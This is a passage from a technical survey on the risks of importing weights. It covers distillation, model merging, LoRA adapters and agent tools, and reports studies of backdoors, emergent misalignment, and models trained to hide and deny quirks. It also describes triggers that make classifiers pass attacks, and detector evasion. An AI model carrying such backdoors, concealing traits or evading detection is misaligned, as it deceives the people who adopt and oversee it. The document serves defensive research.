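In a later post, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee argues that robust unlearning may be impossible without a lot of compute. The same weights support many abilities, so removing one properly means rebuilding much of the network. On this view, removal requires serious damage to the weights, but such damage doesn't guarantee removal.

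Two other studies suggest the opposite. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) compares 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same attempt at recovery. Knowledge removed before the model's general performance began to suffer, defined as a 0.1% rise in its loss on other text, did not come back, but knowledge removed after that point was usually recoverable. This is nearly the reverse of Lee's account, because here the unlearning that damaged general performance was easier to undo. *RepSelect* (2026) reports an unlearning method that withstood fine-tuning in models of 8 and 9 billion weights. When the researchers put five examples of the removed material in the prompt, the model's score on hazardous biology stayed at or below 0.001. A model treated with an older method returned to 0.511, close to the 0.517 of a model that had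 unlearned nothing.

It is hard to say who is right, because the studies tried to recover the capabilities in different ways. Lee and colleagues tested existing removal methods against several recovery attempts on WMDP and found that a method could resist one attempt but fail against another. The strength of a robustness claim therefore depends on which attempts were tested. For an adopter, though, the dispute concerns only how much effort it takes to remove a capability that somebody has already identified.

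### Hidden behaviour that nobody can name

Lee's post also suggests distilling a *deceptively aligned* model, one that behaves well while hiding unsafe tendencies. A fresh student would be trained only on the good behaviour and so learn "what the teacher is pretending to be". The argument is plausible, but the Korean experiments don't test it. The researchers knew the unwanted capability was Korean, suppressed it, and then included Korean text in the distillation data, so the student was trained on the teacher's poor performance in Korean. A developer who suspects an unknown backdoor can't do any of this.

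Abilities and dispositions can also differ in how easily a student relearns them. Korean takes a great deal of text to learn, so a student that has not learned it is a long way from speaking it. A programming model with a backdoor may need no special ability to insert a security hole, because any good programmer knows how to write one. Depriving the student of that ability would ruin it for its job. The developer instead wants to avoid passing on a small rule about when to insert the hole, which can be easy to pick up again.

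Image recognition researchers had tried to remove backdoors by distillation years earlier. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey, describes the aim as knowledge filtering, in which the student learns the task from the teacher but not the link between the trigger and the wrong answer. One early method, neural attention distillation, tries to do this by aligning the student's internal activations with the teacher's. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) came closer to UNDO. It resets part of the student's weights, with the amount varying by layer, and then distills the backdoored model into the student using clean images.

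These methods depend on the student never seeing the trigger's effect. *DHBE* (2023) has no clean images, so it uses a second network to invent inputs on which student and teacher still disagree, and the student learns to match the teacher on those too. Without an additional restriction, this more thorough imitation also gives the student the backdoor. *NBA* (2024) reports that other researchers had already worked on backdoors intended to survive distillation. Wu (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, showed that tampering with the distillation data can give a student a backdoor even when its teacher has none.

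*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses distillation more precisely, with the backdoored model teaching a copy of itself. The teacher receives a prompt without the trigger, the student receives the same prompt with it, and the student learns to answer as if the trigger were not there. This needs no clean model or labelled answers, but someone has to identify the trigger first, which is usually the hardest part.

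### What the outputs give away

A fresh student copies whatever its teacher's outputs show, including mistakes. In one experiment in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025), a teacher had learned to write "tha" for "the", and ordinary distillation passed the error on to its student. A person would notice that error, but it is harder to tell how much a student can work out about things the outputs never openly show.

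In simple models, a teacher's outputs can reveal everything it has learned. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* analyses a case where the teacher is a linear classifier that has memorised random labels. Given the teacher's exact outputs on enough examples, a student of the same design can calculate the teacher's weights and so recover memorised labels it was never shown. A language model is far too complicated for this calculation, but Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* lists a similar possibility among the ways that cleaning a model could fail. The outputs may reveal so much about the teacher that the student develops much the same internal structure, even though none of the examples contains a bad action.

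Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, tested how much distillation reveals about a trait that the teacher conceals. The teachers were 14 versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Each had a hidden quirk, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and had been further trained to deny it. The students learned from the teachers' output probabilities on everyday requests. The researchers then asked the teachers and students about themselves and counted how often each admitted the quirk.

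| Model questioned | Average rate of admitting the quirk |
|---|---|
| Teachers | 22% |
| Students from the teachers' own starting model | 65% |
| Students from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which has the same pre-trained base | 63% |
| Students from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller model with a different base | 18% |

(Each student's figure is the highest it reached during training.) One quirk was to become drastically more cheerful as a conversation went on. The training data contained only single replies, which can't show such a change, yet the students described it in over 80% of their answers. So these students learned what the teacher was hiding, but did not learn to hide it as well.

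The last row of the table is more favorable to Lee's proposal and is consistent with the finding that subliminal learning usually needs a shared starting point. But the students in that row were also much smaller than their teachers, and a model may still have a quirk that its answers don't reveal. None of the students started from random weights, so the kind of student that worked for Korean is still untested on a concealed trait.

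In a second experiment, Prasanna and colleagues found that a simpler trait could pass between models with different bases. They used a teacher from the Qwen family that had a favourite animal, and deleted every answer that hinted at the animal. The Llama student learned mathematics from the remaining answers, but it also named the teacher's favourite 34% of the time. Training 16 times on 1,000 examples, instead of once on 16,000, cut this to 2% without hurting the student's mathematics. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that repeated examples transmit a trait poorly, but Prasanna and colleagues don't know whether repetition would also hold back more complicated traits. Another defence was to tell the student during training that it loved the animal, so that it would not need to adopt the preference, but this worked only when the prompt was specific about the animal.

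Developers have an incentive to use the less protective kind of student because it is cheaper to train. Redwood Research mainly proposes distilling what a model learned in reinforcement learning back into the base model it came from, which is far cheaper than repeating the reinforcement learning. The developer can choose tasks on which the model behaves well and discard suspicious attempts, which it could not do when the model first learned the skill. But that student shares its starting point with the teacher, as did the students that picked up the most quirks. A student that starts from random weights avoids this, but it also has to learn everything the base model already knew, and Redwood Research is unsure whether distillation could reproduce a large base model with even a fifth of the original compute.

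## Merging the weights of several models

Merging combines skills without any training. A developer can use simple arithmetic to combine the weights of a model fine-tuned for programming with those of another fine-tuned for Spanish, and the result takes no more compute to run than either of them. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes merging as a mainstream part of developing language models. Toolkits such as MergeKit automate the arithmetic, and merged models have reached top positions on public leaderboards. *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-alignment against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 160 merged models descend from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone.

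The component models often come from different suppliers, and any of them may have hidden behaviour. Whether an adopter can check each component and then trust the merged model depends on how combining the weights affects a behaviour that only some of the components have.

### From task vectors to a merged model

The components normally share a base model. Let *θ*₀ be the base model's weights and *θ*ᵢ the weights of one of the *N* models fine-tuned from it. Subtracting the base gives that model's *task vector*,

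*τ*ᵢ = *θ*ᵢ − *θ*₀,

which contains everything that fine-tuning changed, wanted or unwanted. The developer may trim the task vectors first, then adds them up, multiplies the sum by a scaling factor *λ* and adds the result back to the base:

*θ*₀ + *λ* Σ*τ*ᵢ.

Suppose a model has only two weights. They are (1.0, 2.0) in the base, (1.4, 2.1) in model A and (0.9, 2.6) in model B. The task vectors are then (0.4, 0.1) for A and (−0.1, 0.6) for B, and their sum is (0.3, 0.7). With *λ* = 1 the merged model is (1.3, 2.7). With *λ* = ½ it is (1.15, 2.35), which is also the average of A and B.

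The same holds for any number of models, because the *N* copies of *θ*₀ in the average add up to exactly one:

(1/*N*) Σ*θ*ᵢ = *θ*₀ + (1/*N*) Σ*τ*ᵢ.

In an equal average of *N* models, each model contributes 1/*N* of its task vector, while the base model's weights count in full however many models are merged. If the base model has a backdoor that none of the fine-tuning disturbed, averaging won't weaken it.

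The common methods differ in how they treat the task vectors. Simple averaging takes the mean of the weights, as above. Task arithmetic adds the task vectors, multiplied by a scaling factor that the developer chooses. TIES discards the smallest changes in each task vector, determines whether the remaining changes to each weight mostly raise or lower it, and averages only the changes in that direction. If TIES discarded the smaller change in each model of the example, only one change would remain for each weight (0.4 and 0.6), and the merged model would be (1.4, 2.6) at *λ* = 1. DARE discards a random share of the changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it discards half, it doubles the others.

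Merging works much better when the components share a base. As Song and Zheng explain, the units in a layer of a network can come in any order without affecting what the network does. Two networks that developers trained separately will usually have matching units in different places, and averaging them mixes unrelated features. Models fine-tuned from one base keep its order. They also stay close together, which limits the damage from averaging. If *ℓ* is a model's loss, a measure of its errors, then for two models

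*ℓ*(average) − ½(*ℓ*₁ + *ℓ*₂) ≤ (*L*/8)‖*θ*₁ − *θ*₂‖²,

where *L* is a limit on how sharply the loss can curve. But *ℓ* is an average over some set of data, so like a test of skill it can miss a backdoor with a rare trigger.

### When a component is misaligned

Hammoud and colleagues showed in a 2024 paper, subtitled *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise safety. This summary of their finding comes from *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026).

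Later work suggests that the damage depends heavily on the other models in the merge. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) used models that had learned to give bad medical or risky financial advice and had also become misaligned on unrelated subjects. This is the emergent misalignment that Betley and colleagues found in models trained on insecure code. Zhou and Rodolà merged such a model with either a benign model or a second misaligned one, and measured how much of the broad misalignment remained.

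| Partner's share of the merge | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, benign partner | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, misaligned partner | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, benign partner | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, misaligned partner | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% |

(With a misaligned partner, 100% would mean that the merge was as misaligned as the weighted average of its two components.)

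In an equal mix of two models, one bad model therefore did little harm here, but two bad models preserved almost all of the misalignment. Those two had learned from different harmful data, but they shared the broad misalignment. This fits the formula, because a change *b* that appears in only one of *N* task vectors shrinks to *b*/*N* in the average, while a change that appears in all of them keeps its full size.

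The broad misalignment also faded faster than the harm the model was trained to do. When the benign partner made up 40% of the merge, the Qwen model that gave bad medical advice kept only 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its bad answers to medical questions. Across 28 such comparisons, Zhou and Rodolà found that the narrow harm persisted significantly more in 22 and significantly less in none. They warn that such a merge "looks safer than it is", because a tester who asks general questions will find little wrong while much of the bad medical advice remains.

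The percentages in the table also depend on a rescaling step that an ordinary developer wouldn't take. Zhou and Rodolà rescaled each partner's changes to the same size as the misaligned model's, so that a 10% share meant the same thing for every partner. Without rescaling, one strongly aligned partner removed both kinds of harm when it made up only a tenth of the merge. An adopter therefore can't predict the result from the shares alone.

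The merging method also affects how much misalignment survives. TIES preserved the least, even though it can keep large changes at full size, as it did in the two-weight example. In a separate comparison with a 10% benign share, Qwen kept 48% of its broad misalignment after TIES and 85% after simple linear merging, and DARE gave about the same result as linear merging. TIES also removed more of the trained behaviour, which suggests that it would weaken useful skills as well.

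Trimming small changes does not remove a model's misalignment either. When Zhou and Rodolà kept only the largest quarter of the changes in a Qwen model's task vector, the model retained 74% of its broad misalignment. Keeping a random quarter preserved none of it. The misalignment depended mainly on the large changes, which trimming keeps.

All of these experiments merged adapters, so their results may not hold when a developer merges all of a model's weights. The misalignment rates also depend on another language model's judgments, though a human annotator agreed with 90% of them in a sample of 62 answers.

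### Diluting a backdoor

*Backdoor Vectors* (2025) treats a backdoor in the same way as a skill, as a change to the weights that can be added and subtracted as a vector. Averaging a backdoored model with *N* − 1 others should then shrink the backdoor's vector to 1/*N* of its size. The attack success rate may not fall in the same proportion, because a network's answers don't change in proportion to its weights.

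Arora, He and colleagues (2024) tested averaging as a defence in *Here's a Free Lunch*. Their main experiments used BERT, a small language model, fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. They made one clean model and five with different backdoors, which the table lists by their published names.

| Attack success rate | Alone | Averaged with the clean model | Average of all six models | Clean model alone |
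|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100.0% | 59.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| InsertSent | 100.0% | 34.7% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Syntactic | 95.7% | 38.5% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| LWS | 97.9% | 66.1% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| BITE | 81.5% | 58.0% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

Merging with one clean model was not enough, since every backdoor still worked on at least a third of the inputs. Averaging all six models worked much better, and the merged model still classified about 93% of ordinary sentences correctly. The last column shows the baseline, which is how often a clean model gives the attacker's answer by mistake. The 47.5% for BITE is high mainly because a clean model already reaches 41.4% on the same inputs.

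Arora and colleagues report that the defence reduced the attack success rate by about 75% on average across their main experiments. It requires no knowledge of the trigger, no further training and no clean model. When they averaged only the five backdoored models, the rates were nearly as low as with all six, because each backdoor had a trigger that the other four models did not share. Five models with the same backdoor would presumably have preserved it, just as the two misaligned models preserved their common misalignment.

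Merging removed the backdoor less completely on other tasks. On QNLI, where the model judges whether a passage answers a question, the average rate fell from 98.9% to 26.5%, still above a clean model's 15.4%, so the merged model kept some of the backdoor.

All six models also did the same task, which is why averaging them reduced accuracy so little. A developer who merges a programming model with a Spanish model wants two different skills, and an equal average halves both task vectors. The developer can raise *λ* to strengthen the skills again, but this strengthens any backdoor by the same factor.

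Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) object in *Lethe* that several models for the same task may not be available. With their defence, the adopter trains a clean model on a small set of clean data, less than 10% of the training samples, and merges it with the suspect model. The defence also adds harmless explanations of key words to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from a possible trigger. Together, these steps reduced attack success rates by up to 98%, but that figure does not isolate the effect of merging.

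### Whether refusals survive

If merging can dilute harmful behaviour, it might also dilute a model's refusals of harmful requests. This often doesn't happen when the components come from a base model that already refuses, because the base enters the merge at full strength. When Chen, Chen and colleagues merged ordinary models for comparison, the merged models never complied with more than 4.2% of plain harmful requests. For Llama-3.1-8B, compliance fell from 8.3% before merging to 2.5% afterwards.

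Refusals are less secure when a merge scales down the task vector that contains them. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merges assistant models with the pre-trained models they came from. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic language, safety scores fell to around the level of the pre-trained models. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed, so merging had weakened the models' safety behaviour without adding dangerous knowledge.

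That paper argues that such a merge is at least as safe as its base, which anyone can already download. This is a reasonable point about the risk of publishing the merge. But a company that replaces its assistant with the merge will care more about how the two compare, and the merge is less safe than the assistant.

Even when refusals survive, other safety skills may not. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small assistant model, to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harmfulness. They fine-tuned another to refuse *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. Then they merged the two with equal shares, using four methods. (SLERP averages along an arc instead of a straight line, and DARE-TIES applies DARE's random deletion before TIES.)

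| Model | Correct harm grades | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Fine-tuned to grade harm | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Fine-tuned to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear merge | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP merge | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES merge | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The merged models refused almost as many jailbreaks as the specialist, but they had largely lost the ability to grade harm. They also refused between 19% and 27% of harmless prompts, compared with 7% for the original model. Counting only refused jailbreaks would have missed both problems.

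The two task vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they did not oppose each other. However, the refusal vector was four to five times as long as the other in every layer. Multiplying both vectors by one half leaves that ratio unchanged, so the refusal vector still had much more effect on the merged model. TIES gives even more influence to large changes. When the two models changed a weight in opposite directions, the refusal model's direction prevailed 73.5% of the time.

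The refusal model had trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading model on about 9,000, so Choudhary and colleagues repeated the experiment with 9,000 for each. Three of the four methods still produced models that graded no more than 10.5% of prompts correctly. The DARE-TIES model reached 20.0%, but its refusal rate fell to 29.2%. No method kept both skills, so the imbalance in data was not the whole explanation. The experiment covered only one pair of skills in a model with a billion weights, and different shares might have worked better. Choudhary and colleagues suggest scaling the task vectors to the same length before merging, but they have not yet tried it.

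### Why checking the parts is not enough

These failures come from combining behaviours that at least one component already had. Ordinary merging seems much worse at creating abilities that the components lack. Zhou and Rodolà studied models that read another model's internal activations and answer questions about them. Two of these models were each trained on a different kind of question, and neither could extract a concealed word from another model more than 9.5% of the time. A model trained on both kinds succeeded 23.7% of the time, but the best merge of the two specialists succeeded only 12.6% of the time.

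This is partly because every weighted sum of two task vectors lies in the plane that contains them both. For Qwen3-8B, the point in that plane closest to the jointly trained model's task vector captured only 37% of that vector's squared length. No choice of *λ*, or of separate scaling factors for the two models, could recover the rest.

Models that individually pass inspection can form an unsafe model when merged. Wang, Wang and colleagues (*From Purity to Peril*, 2025), *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026), and Chen, Chen and colleagues have all shown this.

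In the last of these studies, Chen and colleagues also measured how much dilution helps when one component model carries a dormant backdoor of this kind. They gave the merged models harmful requests that contained the trigger.

| Attack success rate by number of models merged | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average (*λ* = 1/*N*) | 92% | 88% | 17% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Task vectors added at full strength (*λ* = 1) | 96% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 93% |

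Averaging removed the behaviour only when there were enough models, and most of the drop came between three models and four. At full strength, adding more models made almost no difference. It was therefore the smaller share, and not the mere presence of other models, that suppressed the backdoor. (The tests used 120 requests, so a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 2.5%.)

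Adding many task vectors at full strength also damaged ordinary refusals. Without the trigger, the merged model complied with no harmful requests when it had up to five components, but with 24% when it had six and 93% when it had seven. On its own, each component complied with fewer than 5%. Chen and colleagues think the task vectors interfered with each other. Since one of the seven components was the hostile model, the experiment doesn't show whether merging seven ordinary models would have the same effect. Testing the merged model on some harmful requests would have exposed the problem.

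The backdoor was harder to find before merging. One detector gives each prompt a suspicion score. When run on the hostile component, it had between a 50% and 57% chance of scoring a prompt with the trigger above one without it, where 50% is guessing. For the merged models, the chance was between 94% and 100%. Wang and colleagues likewise report that detectors found nothing wrong in their components before merging. However, the first detector's results on the merged models came from prompts that researchers knew contained the trigger. An adopter who doesn't know the trigger could run the detector on incoming prompts, but would learn of the backdoor only when somebody used it.

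The effect of a repair also depends on whether it is done before or after merging. Fine-tuning the hostile component on 200 examples of refusals before merging left the merged model with an attack success rate of at least 94%. The same fine-tuning after merging cut the rate to between 3% and 25%, depending on the merging method. Pruning, which deletes the smallest weights, worked better before merging. It brought the rate to zero for all three merging methods, but when Chen and colleagues pruned after a TIES merge instead, the rate was still 82%. Neither order is reliably better, so an adopter has to test again after the repair.

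Developers should therefore test the finished merge with the shares and method they will use, and in the form in which it will run. Many developers compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, and in one experiment by Chen and colleagues this brought out the hostile component's hidden behaviour without any merging. The tests need to cover every skill the components were supposed to contribute, both harmless and harmful requests, and the special subject of each component. If one component is a medical model, for example, the tests should include medical questions as well as general ones.

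Each component is still worth checking before the merge, because merging can make a problem harder to see. The Qwen model's broad misalignment was obvious before merging but had almost vanished in an equal mix. A developer who saw it at that stage could reject the component instead of relying on the other models to suppress it.

Nobody can test all the possible merges in advance. Seven models give 120 different combinations of two or more, even without varying the shares. A result for one combination may not hold for another. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a developer who tested the equal average of six models would have found no sign of the backdoor. If that developer later dropped four models but kept the hostile one, the attack success rate could have risen to 92%.

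## Loading adapters

An adapter can stay in a separate file, unlike a component of a merged model, so the adopter can load it, switch it off or replace it. This makes adapters the easiest kind of weights to import and remove.

### How an adapter changes a layer

Most of the weights in a language model sit in large tables, or matrices. A layer multiplies its input *x*, a list of numbers, by a matrix *W*. Ordinary fine-tuning can adjust every number in *W*. A LoRA adapter leaves *W* alone and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

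*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the adapter's rank is 16, then *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 new numbers, or 0.8% of the about 16.8 million in *W*. The share is usually smaller for a whole model, because an adapter need not cover every matrix. The rank-16 adapter for Google's Gemma-2-9B in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) has 17.9 million numbers, or 0.19% of the total. In practice, a scaling factor in front of *BA* sets an adapter's strength.

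A small adapter can change every weight in a layer. Suppose *W* is a 3 × 3 weight matrix, *B* is the column (1, 2, −1) and *A* is the row (3, 1, 2). The rows of *BA* are then (3, 1, 2), (6, 2, 4) and (−3, −1, −2), so six numbers change all nine weights. The low rank restricts only the pattern of the changes, since every row of *BA* is a multiple of *A*.

### Sharing, swapping and stacking

An adapter for Llama-2-7B takes up about 10 megabytes, while the model itself takes up 14 gigabytes, according to *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024). *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) shows that using LoRA with a popular software library takes two extra commands. Hugging Face had more than 10,000 adapters in January 2024. By early 2026 it had hundreds of thousands, according to *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling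 LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (Liu, Je and colleagues, 2026). People rarely adopt a whole model from an unknown supplier, but *LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) argues that they are more willing to try an unknown adapter because it takes so little effort.

Software can keep one copy of the base model in memory and calculate *Wx* + *BAx* for each request, so different users can have different adapters. Stacking a second adapter adds another product to the sum. The adopter can also fold *BA* into *W* permanently, which saves the extra calculation but means the adapter is no longer separate from the base model. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) describes an image-generation service in which 20.7% of requests used one adapter and 1.6% used several.

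Adapters that someone has reviewed singly may behave differently together: when Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, added four public adapters to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at full strength, its score fell by 10.5 points on a mathematics test and 18.3 points on a programming test. (Some of the four also lowered scores on their own.)

Many public adapters fail much simpler checks. Aharon and colleagues checked whether an adapter's stated base model exactly matched the one in use, and whether the adapter changed the weights by more than a trivial amount. Only six of 80 randomly chosen adapters passed. One supposed programming adapter, which the researchers had considered for their own experiment, did almost nothing. Another was trained on Llama 3 but offered for Llama 3.1. These checks catch careless publishing, but the researchers acknowledge that a backdoored adapter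 could pass them.

### Hidden behaviour alongside a real skill

An adapter can carry a hidden behaviour together with a real gain in skill. Liu, Liu and colleagues compared clean and compromised adapters for Llama-2-7B. On a programming test, the base model scored 17.4%, the clean adapter 19.8%, and two compromised adapters 19.4% and 22.0%. On a mathematics test, the base model scored 27.7%, the clean adapter 30.2%, and two compromised adapters 29.3% and 29.9%. Someone who checked only whether an adapter improved the model would have accepted all four compromised adapters. One of them mentioned a particular company in 85% of its answers on a certain subject, while the clean adapter never mentioned it there. *LoRATK* reports that a hidden behaviour can be combined with many existing skill adapters without further training, so adapters that look unrelated may carry the same one.

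*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) studied adapters that make a model label prompts as harmless or as attempted attacks. The backdoored adapters labelled an attack as harmless if a trigger phrase came before it. On Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, the strongest backdoors worked every time, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 95%, the same as for clean adapters. Halving the adapter's rank to 8 gave only partial protection, cutting the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 53% with no loss of accuracy on ordinary prompts.

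The trigger cited a numbered technical document, but other phrases could also set off the behaviour. Which ones did so depended on the base model. On the Qwen model, citations of other documents in the same series worked 92% of the time, and similar citations of other organisations' documents worked 20% of the time. In the two strongest adapters for a Llama model with 1 billion weights, trained on the same data, citations of other documents in the series worked only about a quarter of the time. Phrases that began with the same few letters as the trigger, including a string of unrelated words, worked 84% to 90% of the time on average. When Lelle used a second, quite different trigger on the Qwen model, the adapters responded to close variants of it and to almost nothing else.

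### Testing with a list of phrases

Lelle's behavioural detector uses this spreading tendency. It adds each of about 20 phrases to the start of known attacks and records the share *r* of those attacks that the adapter labels harmless. It then calculates the average *r* across all phrases and the gap between the highest *r* and that average. A large gap means one phrase has an unusual effect, while a high average means many do.

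| Model | Phrases related to the trigger on the list? | Backdoored adapters caught | Clean adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | Yes | 30 of 30 | 0 of 4 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | No | 25 or 26 of 30 | 0 of 4 |
| Qwen, 7 billion weights | Yes | 6 of 6 | 0 of 1 |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | Yes | 3 of 3 | 0 of 1 |

The second row gives separate results for the gap and the average. The detector worked without the exact trigger. All the adapters it missed in the second row had weak or unreliable backdoors.

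The table provides very little evidence about false alarms. Lelle set the thresholds for the first two rows just high enough to clear the same four clean adapters used to test for false alarms, so those rows were guaranteed to show zero. The other two rows reuse those thresholds, which is a fairer test, but each has only one clean adapter.

With the second trigger and no related phrases on the list, the gap was useless because the clean adapter scored higher than two of the three backdoored ones. The average identified two of the three backdoored adapters. An adopter who knows nothing about the trigger can't tell whether the list includes anything related to it. The task also made detection easier than it often would be, because a two-label classifier can go wrong in only one way on a known attack. Someone testing a writing assistant would first have to decide what a suspicious answer looks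 like.

### Detectors that read the weights

A detector that reads only the adapter's weights needs no list of phrases and can screen an adapter before anyone runs it. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, built a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters and trained a classifier to tell them apart. It was right nearly 100% of the time on kinds of backdoor it had seen in training. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, used just 20 measurements from one layer. For each of three model families, their detector made no mistakes on 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters it had not seen before, though it had seen the same kinds of backdoor.

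An adopter doesn't know what kind of backdoor to expect, so the results on unfamiliar kinds matter more. When Sun and colleagues trained their classifier on one kind and tested it on another, its accuracy was between 50% and 64% in 11 of 12 cases, where guessing would give 50%. When they modified the method and trained on three kinds, accuracy on the fourth rose to between 90% and 95%.

*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) introduces a new detector and compares it with these two. The table shows how often each detector would rate a backdoored adapter as more suspicious than a clean one, for kinds of backdoor it was not trained on. Guessing would again give 50%.

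| Detector | After training on one other kind | After training on three other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | 48% | 47% |
| PEFTGuard | 82% | 84% |
| Z-PEFT | 87% | 94% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the older methods. The test used a version of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector with five measurements instead of 20, and limited PEFTGuard to 24 hours of training on three kinds. But Z-PEFT also did poorly on some unfamiliar kinds. Its figure was 99.9% on familiar kinds and 64% on one unfamiliar kind from a different data set. When Pitzalis and colleagues left out AdaLoRA, a type of adapter whose rank varies from layer to layer, the figure was 26%, which means the detector usually rated the clean adapters as the more suspicious ones.

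These failures make sense if backdoors have no common signature in the weights. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that backdoored adapters concentrate their changes in a few directions, and that the overall size of the changes is a weak clue. Lelle found nearly the opposite on the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, where measures of size separated clean from backdoored adapters almost perfectly and measures of concentration were close to guessing. The best size measure fell from 100% to 65% on the 7-billion-weight model, because the random seed used in training affected the weights more than the backdoor did. Even on the smaller model, the threshold for rank 16 flagged every rank-32 adapter and no rank-8 adapters, whether or not they were backdoored.

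False alarms would also be a problem for a site that hosts so many adapters. Suppose it screened 200,000, of which 20 had backdoors. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones would produce about 2,000 false alarms. A test on 50 clean adapters can't rule out such a rate, since even a detector that wrongly flags 6% of clean adapters would have about a one in 20 chance of making no mistakes. Hostile suppliers may also try to evade detection. Sun and colleagues found that deliberate changes could get some adapters past their classifier, though the changes often weakened the backdoor. Pitzalis and colleagues did not test against suppliers who know how the detector works.

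### With and without the adapter

A developer can run the same input through a model with an adapter on and off, a comparison that other imported weights often don't allow. If the model always picks the most likely token, any difference between the answers comes from the adapter. This test is most useful once somebody has noticed a problem. If an agent deletes a file for no clear reason, its developer can replay the input without the adapter and see whether the agent still deletes the file. Three stacked adapters give eight combinations to replay, so the developer also needs a record of which adapters were active.

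The comparison is much less effective for finding a backdoor. Without the trigger, the two versions differ only in ways the adopter probably wanted, because adapters are meant to change the answers. The comparison also requires the right base model, and Aharon and colleagues found a mismatch in 66% of the public adapters that would load. If a supplier has merged the adapter into the base model and does not provide the original weights, the adopter cannot make the comparison.

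The clearer advantage of adapters is that they can be removed. Switching off an adapter restores the base model exactly, including any hidden behaviour the base already had. Further training may not remove a behaviour completely, and it only weakened the backdoors in Zhan and colleagues' programming models. But removal can't undo what the system did while the adapter was active, such as deleting files, and a student model distilled during that time may keep the adapter's behaviour.

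Removing the adapter also removes the skill, so some researchers try to repair adapters instead. In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) adjust the directions of an adapter's changes using a trusted base model as a reference, leaving the base model unchanged. They report that this weakened five kinds of backdoor in three models while preserving ordinary performance, and took less than 20 seconds per adapter. Sun and colleagues got their best result by mixing in the original model's weights and then training on clean data. This cut one attack success rate from 100% to 7.2%, close to the 4.6% they measured without an attack, and lowered accuracy by less than a point.

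A second adapter for the same task is a better control for an imported adapter than the base model is, because the two adapters should differ much less. The adopter can train the second adapter on their own data, and may then no longer need the imported one. Liu, Je and colleagues tried 958 public adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 62 tasks. Several improved on the base model, but few did clearly better than an adapter the researchers trained on 100 examples of the task. For many tasks of this kind, relearning the skill therefore takes little more effort than importing it.

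## Installing tools and written skills

People can usually read what a tool or written skill contains, which avoids the main difficulty with adapters. But an agent follows a skill's instructions with whatever access its user has given it, and a tool or skill may change after someone has approved it.

### What the agent reads

A tool consists of a description and a program. The description states what the tool does and what information it needs. The agent writes a request in the required form, the program carries it out, and the agent reads the result. The program may run on the user's own computer or on a *tool server*, which often belongs to another company. *RADAAR* is an ordinary listing on ClawHub, the public registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw. It adds 94 social media tools, all of which forward their requests to the vendor's server. An adopter can see from the listing where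 the requests go, but not what the server does with them.

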